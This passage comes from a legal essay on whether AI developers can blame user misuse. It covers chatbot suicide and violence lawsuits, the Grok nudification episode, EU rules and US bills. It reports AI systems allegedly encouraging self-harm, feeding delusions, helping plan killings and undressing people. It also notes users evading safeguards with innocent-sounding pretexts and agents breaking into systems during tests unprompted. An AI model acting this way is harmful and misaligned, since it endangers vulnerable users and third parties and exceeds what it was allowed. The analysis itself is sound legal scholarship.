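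This is a reason to examine the precaution. It doesn't excuse every manufacturer whose product a criminal uses, because some precautions do work against criminals, as the landlord's security would have in *Kline*. Some careless users, however, will get round any precaution. The burden of the precaution also matters. GM already sold cars with side rails, and Tesla could have lengthened a lockout it had already built. But nobody in *Evans* or *Larsen* thought GM should have made a car in which people could crash without getting hurt.

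An AI developer usually has a closer relationship with its users than GM or a gun manufacturer does. If it runs the model on its own computers, it can see a user's requests and close the account, much as Tesla could see McGee's strikeouts. It may also have published a safety case that describes the criminals it expects. Both facts would make it harder to argue that the misuse was unforeseeable, as AI companies have begun to argue in lawsuits over their chatbots. The developer would do better to argue that the criminal could have got the same help elsewhere, or that no reasonable safeguard would have stopped the attack.

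## How has the misuse defence fared in lawsuits over AI chatbots?

AI companies have raised the misuse defence in court, but no court has yet decided whether it works. Lawsuits over chatbots have so far led to a few preliminary rulings and some settlements, but no verdict. OpenAI set out the defence most fully in *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents filed the case in San Francisco that August.

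| Case | What the claimants allege | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | A chatbot app contributed to a teenager's suicide | Settled, after most claims survived a motion to dismiss |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | ChatGPT contributed to Adam Raine's suicide | Grouped with 11 similar cases in February 2026 |
| Soelberg estate's federal suit | ChatGPT fed a man's delusions before he killed his mother and himself | Judge refused to halt it in April 2026 |
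| Florida State University suit | ChatGPT helped a gunman plan a mass shooting | OpenAI asked for dismissal, and a victim's widow opposed it in October 2026 |
| Florida's action | ChatGPT is a dangerous product that contributed to shootings and suicides | Filed in June 2026 |
| Eight other states' actions | OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety | Filed in October 2026 |

### What the Raine family alleges

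Adam started using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork, and later confided in it about his mental health. *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (Edelson, Wade-Scott and colleagues, 2025), written by his parents' lawyers, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him to depend on it, gave him information about methods of suicide and discouraged him from confiding in his mother.

The family makes seven claims against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Two are for strict product liability, which does not require proof of carelessness, and two are for negligence. Each pair has one claim about the product's design and one about missing warnings. The other three are for unfair business practices, wrongful death, and the losses Adam could have claimed had he lived. The family wants damages and a court order requiring better safeguards for minors.

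In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. The family says ChatGPT fails both tests. They allege that OpenAI instructed the model to refuse requests about self-harm but also to "assume best intentions", and never made it end a dangerous conversation. They add that a safer design was available, because ChatGPT already refused requests for copyrighted text such as song lyrics.

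The comparison with song lyrics is imperfect because refusing to print lyrics hurts nobody, whereas ending a conversation with someone in distress might leave that person alone at a bad moment. But this objection applies less to the other measures the family argues OpenAI could have taken, such as notifying the parents or insisting on directing their son to human help.

### OpenAI's answer and the family's reply

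OpenAI filed its response on 25 November 2025. According to the news report *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, the company argued that if anything could be called a cause of the death, Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" had at least contributed. OpenAI's terms barred people under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's or guardian's consent, and prohibited using it for suicide or self-harm or bypassing its safeguards.

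OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It said that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that other people had failed to respond to his distress. It added that GPT-4o, the model he used, had passed thorough mental health testing before release.

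Lawyers often list every available defence at this stage because they may lose the right to raise one later, so the list does not show which arguments OpenAI thinks are strongest. Even if the misuse argument does not defeat the claim, it may reduce the damages OpenAI owes, because California reduces damages by the injured person's share of the fault. California courts, however, judge a minor's conduct against that of a reasonably careful child of the same age.

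Jay Edelson, the family's lead lawyer, called the filing "disturbing" and said OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". If the product was built to draw people into long, personal conversations, having one was not misuse. OpenAI can reply that Adam got round the safeguards by giving harmless-sounding reasons for his questions, and his parents accept that he did.

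The referrals are good evidence that OpenAI tried to protect users. But if ChatGPT gave someone the same advice more than 100 times without effect, it is harder to argue that the advice was enough. Tesla had a similar problem after the Key Largo crash, because Autopilot had already locked the driver out 23 times.

Outsiders can't yet judge the conversations for themselves. OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family had quoted "selective portions" that needed more context, and that it had given the court the transcripts under seal. OpenAI added in December that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

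On 3 February, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) grouped the Raine case with 11 others so that one judge could manage them all. OpenAI had supported this and the Raines had opposed it. The order paused all twelve cases until a trial judge was assigned. In March, OpenAI's *Update on mental health-related work* said this would happen within days. The proceeding was still open in October, when *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported that lawyers expected four new cases to join it. No court has decided whether Adam misused ChatGPT, whether its design was defective, or whether it caused his death.

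### Is a chatbot a product?

Strict liability applies to products, and courts have traditionally distinguished a product from the ideas it contains. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a guidebook to identify edible mushrooms. A federal appeals court refused to apply product liability to the book's contents. If judges treat ChatGPT's answers like the text of a book, the Raines could lose their strict-liability claims. Their negligence claims do not require ChatGPT to be a product, which is one reason for bringing both.

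The most important ruling so far concerns Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia sued its maker in October 2024 after her teenage son's suicide. Lawyers who brought the case describe it as the first wrongful-death suit against an AI company in the United States. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal trial court in Orlando, refused to dismiss most of the claims. Center for Humane Technology's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability*, which carries statements from Garcia's side, reports that those claims could proceed against the company, its two founders and Google. Google was a defendant partly because Garcia alleged that it had supplied components of the product, so suppliers may have to defend themselves in court alongside the company that runs the app.

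Conway treated the app as a product only for Garcia's complaints about its design, not for complaints about ideas expressed in the conversations. At that early stage, she also declined to accept that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the claims. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether the law would allow the claim. Conway therefore did not decide whether the app was defective or had caused the death.

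Her distinction is easy to apply to a missing age check, which is a matter of design, but harder to apply to a chatbot that agrees too readily with a distressed user. The chatbot's harmful sentences express something, but no author wrote them in advance, and the tendency to produce them comes from how the developer trained the model. The family would call that tendency a design defect, while OpenAI could say that the family is really objecting to what ChatGPT said.

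Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. Companies settle for many reasons, including to avoid a trial about a child's death, so the settlement does not establish that the product was defective or that a misuse defence would have failed. Conway's ruling does not bind the California courts, which still have to decide the point for ChatGPT.

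### Can terms of use move the risk?

OpenAI says Adam broke its terms of use, and it also relies on a clause in them under which people use ChatGPT at their "sole risk".

The clause is probably the weakest part of its answer. Minors can cancel most contracts in California, so the clause may not bind Adam's estate even if he accepted it. Under the 1998 Restatement, a disclaimer does not defeat an otherwise valid claim for personal injury from a new product; otherwise, any manufacturer could escape product liability by including a disclaimer with its product.

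The rules are more useful to OpenAI as evidence that Adam was partly at fault. But a company that forbids using its chatbot for self-harm must have foreseen that somebody might try. That makes it harder for OpenAI to call Adam's use "unforeseeable", even though the same rule helps it call the use "unauthorized". The age rule has a similar weakness if OpenAI did little to enforce it, and the family alleges that ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded that Adam was 16.

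Adam's parents are also claiming for their own losses, and they did not agree to bear the risk of his using ChatGPT. OpenAI may argue that any defence it would have had against Adam should also apply to their claim. It has no such argument against strangers, because a contract with a user can't take away the rights of somebody the user harms. The terms of that contract might still help show that the user was to blame.

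### Does Section 230 protect a chatbot's answers?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. It is the main reason people usually can't sue a social network over what its users post. OpenAI says Section 230 bars the Raines' claims too.

Under the statute, anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information is its provider. A social network hosts posts that its users wrote, but ChatGPT generates its own replies, which makes OpenAI at least partly responsible for them. The company could argue that the model learned from other people's writing and was responding to what the user typed. That argument might work if ChatGPT had quoted a web page, but it seems weak for advice that ChatGPT composed for one teenager.

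The ruling in Garcia's case did not reject a Section 230 defence, because Character.AI based its motion on the First Amendment, although Stan (2026) writes in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that courts have already rejected such defences for chatbots. Judges have said more about Section 230 in cases about social media design. In November 2025 a California judge again refused to apply it to claims that platforms had harmred young users' mental health, as Atkins (2025) reports in *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*. She sent three cases to trial, and in March 2026 the jury in the first awarded the claimant $6 million.

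That verdict concerned a service that mostly shows people other users' posts, not a chatbot. But if Section 230 does not protect the design of such a service, it would be strange for it to protect the design of one that writes its own content. No appeals court has yet decided whether Section 230 protects the design of chatbots.

### What OpenAI's own records could prove

The family's best reply to the "unforeseeable use" defence may come from OpenAI's own systems. Edelson and colleagues allege that those systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. They say flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. If a court accepts these figures, OpenAI will struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the danger to Adam.

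OpenAI might answer that nobody was reading the flags, but the family would not have to prove what a particular employee knew, because negligence law also covers what a company should have known. OpenAI could more reasonably argue that its detector makes mistakes. The complaint itself alleges a serious one, that the detector gave an image from Adam's final conversation a risk score of zero.

Many flags can together be strong evidence even if each one is unreliable. Suppose a detector wrongly scores one in 10,000 harmless messages above 90%. Someone who sends 10,000 harmless messages will get about one such score on average, and will almost never get 23 if the errors are independent. The errors may not be independent, since a nurse preparing a course on suicide prevention could set off the detector many times. So a record of 23 such scores might not justify closing an account automatically,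 but it would be a good reason for a person to review the account.

The lawsuit also challenges the testing behind OpenAI's claim that the model was safe. In August 2025 OpenAI published results for GPT-4o on requests for self-harm instructions. The model handled 100% of them properly in single-question tests, but only 73.5% in longer conversations. The family infers that OpenAI had relied almost entirely on single-question tests when it released GPT-4o. If so, the release depended on the assumption that short tests would predict behaviour in long conversations. OpenAI has since acknowledged that its safeguards are less reliable in long conversations.

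These results do not prove that OpenAI knew about the weakness in time, because it published the lower figure four months after Adam died. The two sets of tests may also have differed in difficulty. The family's better argument is that OpenAI expected long conversations and could have tested them before release. To answer that, OpenAI will need to show what its "thorough" mental health testing involved.

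Even if the harm was foreseeable, OpenAI may argue that it had no legal duty to prevent it. It could cite *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), in which California's highest court held that church counsellors who were not therapists had no duty to prevent a young man's suicide by referring him to professionals. But the parents in *Nally* complained mainly that the counsellors had done too little, whereas the Raines say ChatGPT made things worse, which is closer to an ordinary claim that a product caused harm.

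### When a user harms someone else

OpenAI can blame Adam for part of what happened because he was the user. When a user attacks somebody else, OpenAI can't blame the victim in the same way, but it can blame the attacker and argue that it couldn't have predicted the attack.

The difference between self-harm and harm to others has already come up in lawsuits over a man named Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Both estates sued OpenAI, hers in a California state court and his in a federal one. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the son's case because the other covered the same events. He refused in April 2026 and, Courthouse News reports, accused the company of misstating the law. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, he wrote that whether ChatGPT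 encouraged harm to others in a way that caused Adams's death is "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it encouraged the self-harm that caused her son's.

Seeborg ruled only on whether the two cases could proceed at the same time, but his point affects the misuse defence. A jury might decide that Soelberg was largely responsible for his own death and reduce what his estate receives. That would not justify reducing the compensation for his mother's death, although OpenAI could still ask the jury to assign Soelberg a share of the blame for her death.

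A widow whose husband was killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman and helped him plan the attack. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss her suit. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it had no way of knowing about the gunman's plan and no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him. The court has yet to rule.

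OpenAI's argument about warnings has some support in the law, which does not generally require people to protect strangers from crimes committed by others. California's highest court made an exception in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), holding that a psychotherapist who should recognise that a patient is seriously dangerous must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. Not all other states have followed that ruling, and OpenAI would say that it is not a therapist. Requiring it to report every alarming conversation would also mean reporting many harmless users to the police.

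But the argument addresses only part of the widow's case, because she also alleges that ChatGPT actively helped the gunman. Even if a company has no duty to report a customer, it might still have a duty not to supply a product that helps him plan a shooting. The result may then depend on what the gunman typed. Perhaps no reasonable safeguard would have connected a series of separate, innocent-looking questions, but OpenAI would find it much harder to say that it could not have known if he made his purpose plain.

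OpenAI also appears to be relying on the right to free speech. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports the widow's reply that the First Amendment can't shield the company's conduct. Conway's ruling helps her on this point, but it was a preliminary decision by a trial judge, and other trial judges can disagree with it.

Another suit followed in November 2026. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes an allegation that ChatGPT strengthened a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then produced a "personalized plan" for murdering him. If the allegation is true, the misuse defence would be harder to make here than in a case where an attacker hid their purpose behind innocent questions, because ChatGPT could not have written such a plan without being asked for help with a murder.

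### States that sue over the safety claim itself

On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Stan reports that the complaint calls ChatGPT a dangerous product that has contributed to mass shootings and driven users to suicide, and that the attorney general wants to hold Altman personally liable. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) thinks the lawsuit will probably serve as a model for other suits against chatbot companies, whether or not Florida wins.

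Eight more states sued on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to Bernard and Hendrix, they mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming without basis that harmful products were safe. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. The suits raise the test incidents of 2026 too. The states cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face intrusion, and Iowa makes a separate claim about the company's testing of autonomous agents.

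The misuse defence is less useful when a state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public. In a suit over a death, OpenAI can argue that the user's conduct was the real cause. A deception claim instead depends on whether the company's statements about safety were true, however any one user behaved. If OpenAI told parents that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers, but its safeguards worked reliably only in short conversations, the statement could have been misleading even if no teenager had come to harm.

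OpenAI has reasonable replies. Courts often treat vague praise of a product as sales talk not to be taken literally, so the states will need statements specific enough to be false. The company also disclosed some of the limits of its safeguards in August 2025, which should help it defend later statements if parents were likely to see the disclosure.

In the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI treats Adam's evasion of its safeguards as misuse. The states suing OpenAI cite how easily people can get round some of those safeguards as evidence that it should not have called its products safe. Both sides can be right about a determined attacker who needed weeks to get round them. But if a teenager in distress can do it by giving a harmless-sounding reason, the states have the better argument, because OpenAI should have expected users to do that.

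## What do statutes require developers to foresee?

Judges decide after an injury whether a company should have expected it. Legislators can settle part of that question in advance by specifying what a developer must plan for. They can require it to plan for the use it intended, to plan for misuse it could have foreseen, or to abide by what it told the public about safety. European law relies heavily on foreseeable misuse, with some large exceptions, while the American laws now in force for the most advanced models mainly hold companies to their published promises.

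| Text | Status on 5 December 2026 | What counts against the developer |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Law, but postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Ignoring the risks of intended use or foreseeable misuse |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Voluntary | Ignoring the foreseeable context of use |
| EU ban on nudification systems | Law, applies since 2 December 2026 | A forbidden purpose, or missing safeguards |
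| EU Product Liability Directive | Law, for products marketed from 9 December 2026 | Less safety than the public may expect |
| California SB 53 | Law, in force since January 2026 | Breaking its own framework, or misleading the public |
| AI LEAD Act | Federal bill | Defective design, missing warnings, broken promises |
| SAFE AI Act | Federal discussion draft | Its models' unintended actions against third parties |
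| Illinois SB 3444 | State bill | Intent, recklessness, or unpublished safety documents |

### Two definitions in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, has been taking effect in stages since 2024. In the Act, a "provider" is a company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name. The European Commission's *Article 3*, a page in its online edition of the Act, defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, technical documents, and "promotional or sales materials and statements". An advertisement can therefore widen the intended purpose, whatever the manual says. This rule would have caused problems for Tesla, whose publicity conflicted with its manual.

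"Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use outside the intended purpose that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". Those systems can include other AI systems, so the definition seems to cover an agent that obeys instructions another agent planted.

High-risk systems include those used in employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, the provider of such a system must identify the foreseeable risks of its intended use, then estimate the risks that may emerge in that use "and under conditions of reasonably foreseeable misuse". The provider must also update this assessment with what it learns after release and adopt measures to control the risks.

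The clause on adopting measures mentions only the risks of intended use, but a provider probably has to reduce the risks of misuse, not just estimate them, because a later paragraph requires it to reduce all the risks it has evaluated as far as technically feasible. The Act's testing requirements are less demanding. Tests must show that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose and meets the Act's other requirements, and the provider chooses pass marks to suit that purpose. The article does not expressly require testing against an adaptive attack.

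*Recital 65*, an explanatory paragraph that guides how courts read the Act, ties foreseeable misuse to "readily predictable human behaviour", much as the ISO 21448 standard does for road vehicles. It adds that providers should not have to train a system further specifically to address such misuse, although it encourages them to consider doing so. This is a large concession to chatbot providers, since training a chatbot to refuse is one of its main safeguards.

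None of these high-risk rules apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Providers of systems for the listed uses now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and providers of AI in products already covered by EU safety law have until 2 August 2028.

Even then, a general chatbot won't be high-risk unless somebody intends it for one of these uses. If a customer turns it into a hiring tool, the customer becomes the provider. The original developer must then hand over documentation and explain known failure modes, unless it has "clearly specified" that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A single sentence to that effect can release the developer from this duty. OpenAI can't expect its "sole risk" clause to protect it as much.

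### A voluntary code for general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models, which it treats as posing "systemic risk". These duties apply based on computing power and capability rather than stated purpose. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on managing such risks, supports this approach because these models can be dangerous "regardless of intended use".

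A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. Under the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories accept that they should assess a model in context, including, "as reasonably foreseeable", the system around it, other software that people may integrate it into, and the computing power available when it runs. This partly answers Habli and colleagues' complaint that safety cases examine models in isolation. A developer that expected customers to connect its model to email and a web browser would have followed the principle poorly if it had tested only a chatbot without those tools.

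The Code's eighth commitment also addresses the missing duty holder by requiring a company to assign responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) says that this point most needs clarification and offers a detailed checklist. Naming a risk owner does not move legal liability from the company to that person, but it makes a hazard less likely to go unassessed, as H73 did on the Nimrod.

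Georgetown's CSET, a policy research centre, describes the Code as a voluntary tool that may still shape expectations around the world. The Digital Omnibus states that such codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity", so a signatory can follow the Code and still breach the Act. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement by its AI Office and national authorities. *Catastrophic Liability* points out that voluntary standards also gain force through lawsuits, because a court deciding whether a developer was careless can look at what its competitors had agreed to do.

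### Does the nudification ban depend on purpose or on safeguards?

Around the start of 2026, users of Elon Musk's social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. Grok, built by Musk's company xAI, often complied and posted the results publicly. Many images showed women in bikinis or underwear, and some showed children.

Musk first placed responsibility on users, writing that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. X repeated the warning and said it would remove illegal material and suspend accounts. It then restricted image generation on X to paying customers, and within days announced that it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Musk was right that the users were to blame, but the later restrictions suggest that xAI could have added safeguards earlier, when it already knew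 that people use image generators to undress others.

Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) reports that EU lawmakers agreed on the ban after "global outrage" over Grok's images. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*, it became applicable on 2 December 2026. It covers realistic intimate images of identifiable people made without their consent, as well as child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the law by putting a system on the market in either of two situations:

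- The provider intends the system to make such material.
- Such material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards".

The maker's purpose is enough for a breach, but an innocent purpose is no defence if the safeguards are missing. The safeguards must reliably prevent the material, "taking into account reasonably foreseeable misuse", and correct any misuse that the provider observes or learns about from reports. A member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the law called it "an outright ban on AI nudification apps", according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. That is accurate for apps made for nudification, but for a general image generator the law works more like a safety requirement.

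If the ban had applied to Grok at the time, xAI could probably have answered the charge of a forbidden purpose by saying that Grok was a general tool. Its defence on safeguards would have been weak, because users repeatedly got the images by typing ordinary requests in public. The outcome was therefore foreseeable and reproducible, and it needed no technical skill. Blaming users would not have helped, because under the law, providers are expected to plan for what users do. Suspending accounts counts towards correcting misuse, but it happens only after the image has been made.

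However, the ban would not have covered much of what made people angry. It applies only if the image reveals intimate parts or shows sexually explicit activity, and the Omnibus expressly excludes partly nude images that do neither. Most pictures of adults in bikinis would therefore still be legal under this rule, though other laws may forbid them.

Companies and public bodies that use AI systems break the ban only if they intend to make the forbidden material. The Act doesn't treat people who use AI for private, non-professional reasons as deployers, so if they make such an image, criminal law applies instead. The provider faces fines of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

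The hardest question will be how good the safeguards have to be. The binding text requires them to "reliably prevent" the material. Under the explanatory text, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. In a hypothetical case where users make ten million attempts a month and a filter stops 99.9% of them, the system would still produce 10,000 illegal images a month. The provider could defend that filter if nobody had a better one and the provider corrected the failures it found, but not if a competitor's filter let through a tenth as many.

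The law is also hard to apply to open-weight models. The provider is not responsible for results that require "significant technical modification", and retraining a model to remove its refusals seems significant. But once somebody has published an altered model, a user can install it in minutes. The law does not specify whether "significant" refers to the size of the change or the effort it takes. The explanatory text says only that corrective measures should be reasonable given how the provider released the system, including as open source.

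The safeguards it lists include refusal training, which contrasts with the concession in *Recital 65*. For this one kind of harm, legislators judged the misuse so predictable and damaging that a provider should have to design against it.

### A new law on defective products

The AI Act lets authorities fine a company, whereas product liability lets an injured person claim compensation from it. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and clarifies that software, including an AI system, is a product even if people only access it online. A claimant does not have to prove carelessness. The directive covers products marketed after 8 December 2026, corrected from "after 9 December 2026" in the original text, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Products marketed earlier remain under the old rules, though a substantial update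 can count as a new product.

A product is defective if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. A court must consider, among other things, the product's reasonably foreseeable use. The Commission's 2022 proposal referred to "reasonably foreseeable use and misuse", as the EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* shows. The final article drops "and misuse", but the explanatory text still includes "misuse that is not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as lapses of concentration or the behaviour of children. It also states that warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

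How the Directive would treat misuse of AI depends on the user and what they do. A person in distress might confide in a chatbot for weeks and come to harm. That use is lawful and predictable, and the Directive covers medically recognised psychological injury as well as death. The company can't use its terms to exclude liability to the injured person, but it can ask the court to reduce the compensation if that person was partly at fault. It might also argue that the harm came from information, which the Directive does not treat as a product. The EU's highest court held in 2021 that a newspaper was not a defective product merely because it printed dangerous health advice. That argument is weaker for a chatbot, because software produces the words and the claimant can object to how the company designed that software.

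Suppose an outsider hijacks a user's AI agent, which then deletes the family photographs. If the agent was less secure than the public may expect, its developer owes the user the full loss, including the cost of restoring the data. Under the Directive, "an act or omission of a third party" does not reduce the developer's liability, and the example given is someone who exploits a security weakness. The developer can try to recover the money from the hijacker. Florida's rule instead left the Key Largo victims to collect most of their losses from the driver.

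The result is least certain if the user is the criminal. The explanatory text's definition of reasonably foreseeable use refers to "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". A developer would argue that helping a poisoner falls outside that definition because poisoning is unlawful, even if it is predictable. But the definition appears in a passage about obvious malfunctions, and foreseeable use is only one of the circumstances a court must consider. The victim can answer that the public is entitled to expect a chatbot not to help with murder. No court has yet had to choose between these readings.

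A developer gains little by not looking for problems. It can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect using the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, but its own ignorance is not enough for this defence. Published research on adaptive attacks would therefore count against a developer that had never read it. Finland doesn't allow the defence. Courts can also order a developer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A breach of the AI Act may therefore help a claimant.

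Under one provision, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside its maker's control and then markets the result becomes a manufacturer. Unless product-safety rules set their own threshold, a change is substantial only if the original maker did not foresee it in its initial risk assessment. A developer whose assessment describes in detail how attackers could retrain its open-weight model may therefore keep responsibility that a competitor with a vaguer assessment could pass on. This is a reason to tighten the definition, since the law should encourage detailed assessments.

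The Directive would have done little for the victims of the 2026 test incidents. It compensates people, not companies such as Hugging Face, and it does not cover leaked data or purely financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an agent under its own brand will owe compensation for injuries without proof of fault, but not for money the agent loses. A developer also has a defence if it never put the product on the market or into service.

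Governments have to turn the Directive into national law by 9 December, and many are late. Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished by late summer, twelve with drafts, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Until a country acts, people injured there will generally have to rely on its existing law, because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies.

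The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over careless conduct, but withdrew it in 2025. The test incidents have revived interest in it, and the debate now includes harm during testing. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviews the Italian MEP Brando Benifei about the gaps the withdrawal left. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that lawmakers are split over bringing such rules back. A Green MEP said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". The comparison is a good defence of the Directive that Europe already has, which covers both exploding chargers and dangerous software. The leaked data and company losses of 2026 are better arguments for a second law.

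### American laws that hold companies to their word

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. It defines such a risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about these risks, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach but does not apply until 2027.

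These laws require developers to foresee a short list of disasters and leave most of the details to them. Under California's law, a developer's framework must cover theft of unreleased model weights by insiders as well as outsiders, but the developer decides how much protection is enough. If the dispute over Anthropic's footnote on insiders came up under this law, the state would probably ask whether Anthropic had misled anyone about its framework, not whether excluding cloud executives was wise. A developer can reduce its legal risk by promising less, but it then has to publish the weaker promise for customers and critics to read.

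Federal law offers less protection. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), Allie Maloney writes that no federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harm to children. Maloney wants Congress to require precautions against reasonably foreseeable harms to minors, and published evaluations showing that companies have taken them.

### Bills that add liability and bills that remove it

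The AI LEAD Act, a bipartisan Senate bill from 2025, would apply product liability to AI systems nationwide. The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary lists claims for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty and unreasonably dangerous products. The warranty claim would hold a developer to its promises, while the design claim would involve foreseeability, as it already does in American courts. Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* adds that a deployer might be held liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. Maloney notes, for example, that Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and that its technology will probably remain in use under licence.

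Another federal proposal, the Trump America AI Act, is only a discussion draft. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) says the act would give developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm.

The main objection is that developers should not be held liable for other people's crimes. The White House took this position in its National Policy Framework of March 2026, which advises against state laws that hold developers liable for other people's illegal use of their models. The framework only makes recommendations to Congress and does not itself change the law. *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* (Tran, 2026) identifies a grey area between punishing a developer for a user's act and requiring it to design a safer product. The European nudification ban falls in this area. A provider fined under the ban could say it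 was being punished for its users' offences, and the regulator could answer that leaving out the safeguards was the provider's own act. The regulator seems to have the better argument if affordable safeguards existed, but not if a user got around good ones.

Other bills would offer developers protection from liability in return for disclosure. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, described in VentureBeat's *Senator’s RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025), would offer conditional protection from lawsuits to developers that disclose how they train and specify their models. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would protect a developer from liability for "critical harms" if it had published a safety protocol and transparency report and "did not intentionally or recklessly cause the critical harms". A developer could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by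 the EU's safety and security requirements.

Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that the bill counts the death or serious injury of 100 or more people as a critical harm. A developer that was careless but not reckless could be sued if 99 people died but not if 100 did. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known risk, so a developer that should have foreseen a disaster but didn't would owe nothing under the bill. The EU's Product Liability Directive would instead judge the developer by what the best-informed expert could have discovered. Supporters of the bill can argue that a single catastrophe could bankrupt any company, and that a shield gives developers a reason to publish.

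The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter control of AI, has drafted a model state law that would do the opposite. It treats the developer as the manufacturer unless somebody "substantially and unforeseeably alters" the model. A developer of open-weight models would usually remain responsible after someone removed a model's refusals, because that change is foreseeable. The draft also lets victims collect from any company at fault and voids contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability to others. A second draft from the Future of Life Institute (2026) proposes strict liability on the ground that it would encourage developers to make models safe before release. That incentive works only if the company can pay, so such a law would need an insurance requirement to deal with the kind of disaster the Illinois bill addresses.

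In 2026, AI agents broke into real systems during tests although nobody had asked them to, which fits neither intended use nor foreseeable misuse. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to the newsletter Transformer. Hugging Face would be an obvious example.

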